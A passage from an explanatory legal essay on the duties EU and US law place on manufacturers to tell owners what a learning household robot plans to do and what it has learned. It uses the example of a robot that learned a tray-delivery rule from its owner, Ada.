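The right of access has two gaps. First, if the robot's memory never leaves the house and the company cannot read it, the company may argue that it isn't responsible for the data. Second, the right covers personal data, not the robot's behaviour as such. A stored note that "Ada is usually on the sofa at eight" is clearly about Ada. But the rule "At eight, take the tray to whoever sits on the sofa" names nobody, so the company could argue that it need not disclose the rule, even though the robot learned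 it from Ada and it is what she needs to know.

ISO 13482, an international safety standard, deals more directly with robots like Ada's. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile ones that fetch and carry, and treats wrong autonomous decisions as a hazard that designers must reduce. ISO has since worked on a revision that covers service robots more broadly. Such standards are voluntary, but under Article 20 of the Machinery Regulation, a machine that follows one is presumed to meet the requirements it covers if the EU has published a reference to the standard for that purpose. A future edition could therefore turn a general duty to communicate planned actions into a specific test, as IEEE 7001 tries to do for transparency.

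### What the robot will do and what it has learned

| Law | What the robot is about to do | What the robot has learned |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.1.6(g) | Yes, to operators, where relevant | Only if "why" includes the learned rule |
| Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.2.1 | No | Safety decisions only, and only to authorities |
| Product Liability Directive, Article 9 | No | If a court orders it after harm, and only if records exist |
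| AI Act, Article 13 | No | No specific duty to home owners |
| GDPR, Article 15 | No | Personal data, to the person it concerns |

The clearest duty to inform the owner during normal use therefore covers planned actions. A robot could announce every trip correctly, and its manufacturer could answer every request for data, without anyone telling Ada that the robot has learned to bring the tray to whoever sits on the sofa. The Machinery Regulation may still require the manufacturer to prevent the robot from learning that rule, but the manufacturer can only prevent dangers it has foreseen.

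### The duty to warn in the United States

American product liability law varies by state, but an inadequate warning can itself make a product defective. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the law, applies this rule when reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk (section 2(c)). A warning doesn't excuse a poor design under the Restatement either. If the company could reasonably have fitted a lock, it can't just warn Ada about the tray and leave a significant risk in place. An older rule, which some courts have followed, is more favorable to manufacturers because it lets them assume that people will read and heed a warning.

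Section 10 of the Restatement also recognises a duty to warn after the sale. It applies if a reasonable seller would give a warning, which depends on four conditions:

1. The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
2. It can identify the people to warn, who are probably unaware of the risk.
3. It can reach them, and they can act on the warning.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

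An app makes it easy to identify and reach owners. The first condition is harder to meet, because the sofa rule may exist only on Ada's robot. If the company had heard of similar mistakes in other homes, it would have much more reason to warn her, even if it had never seen her robot's rules.
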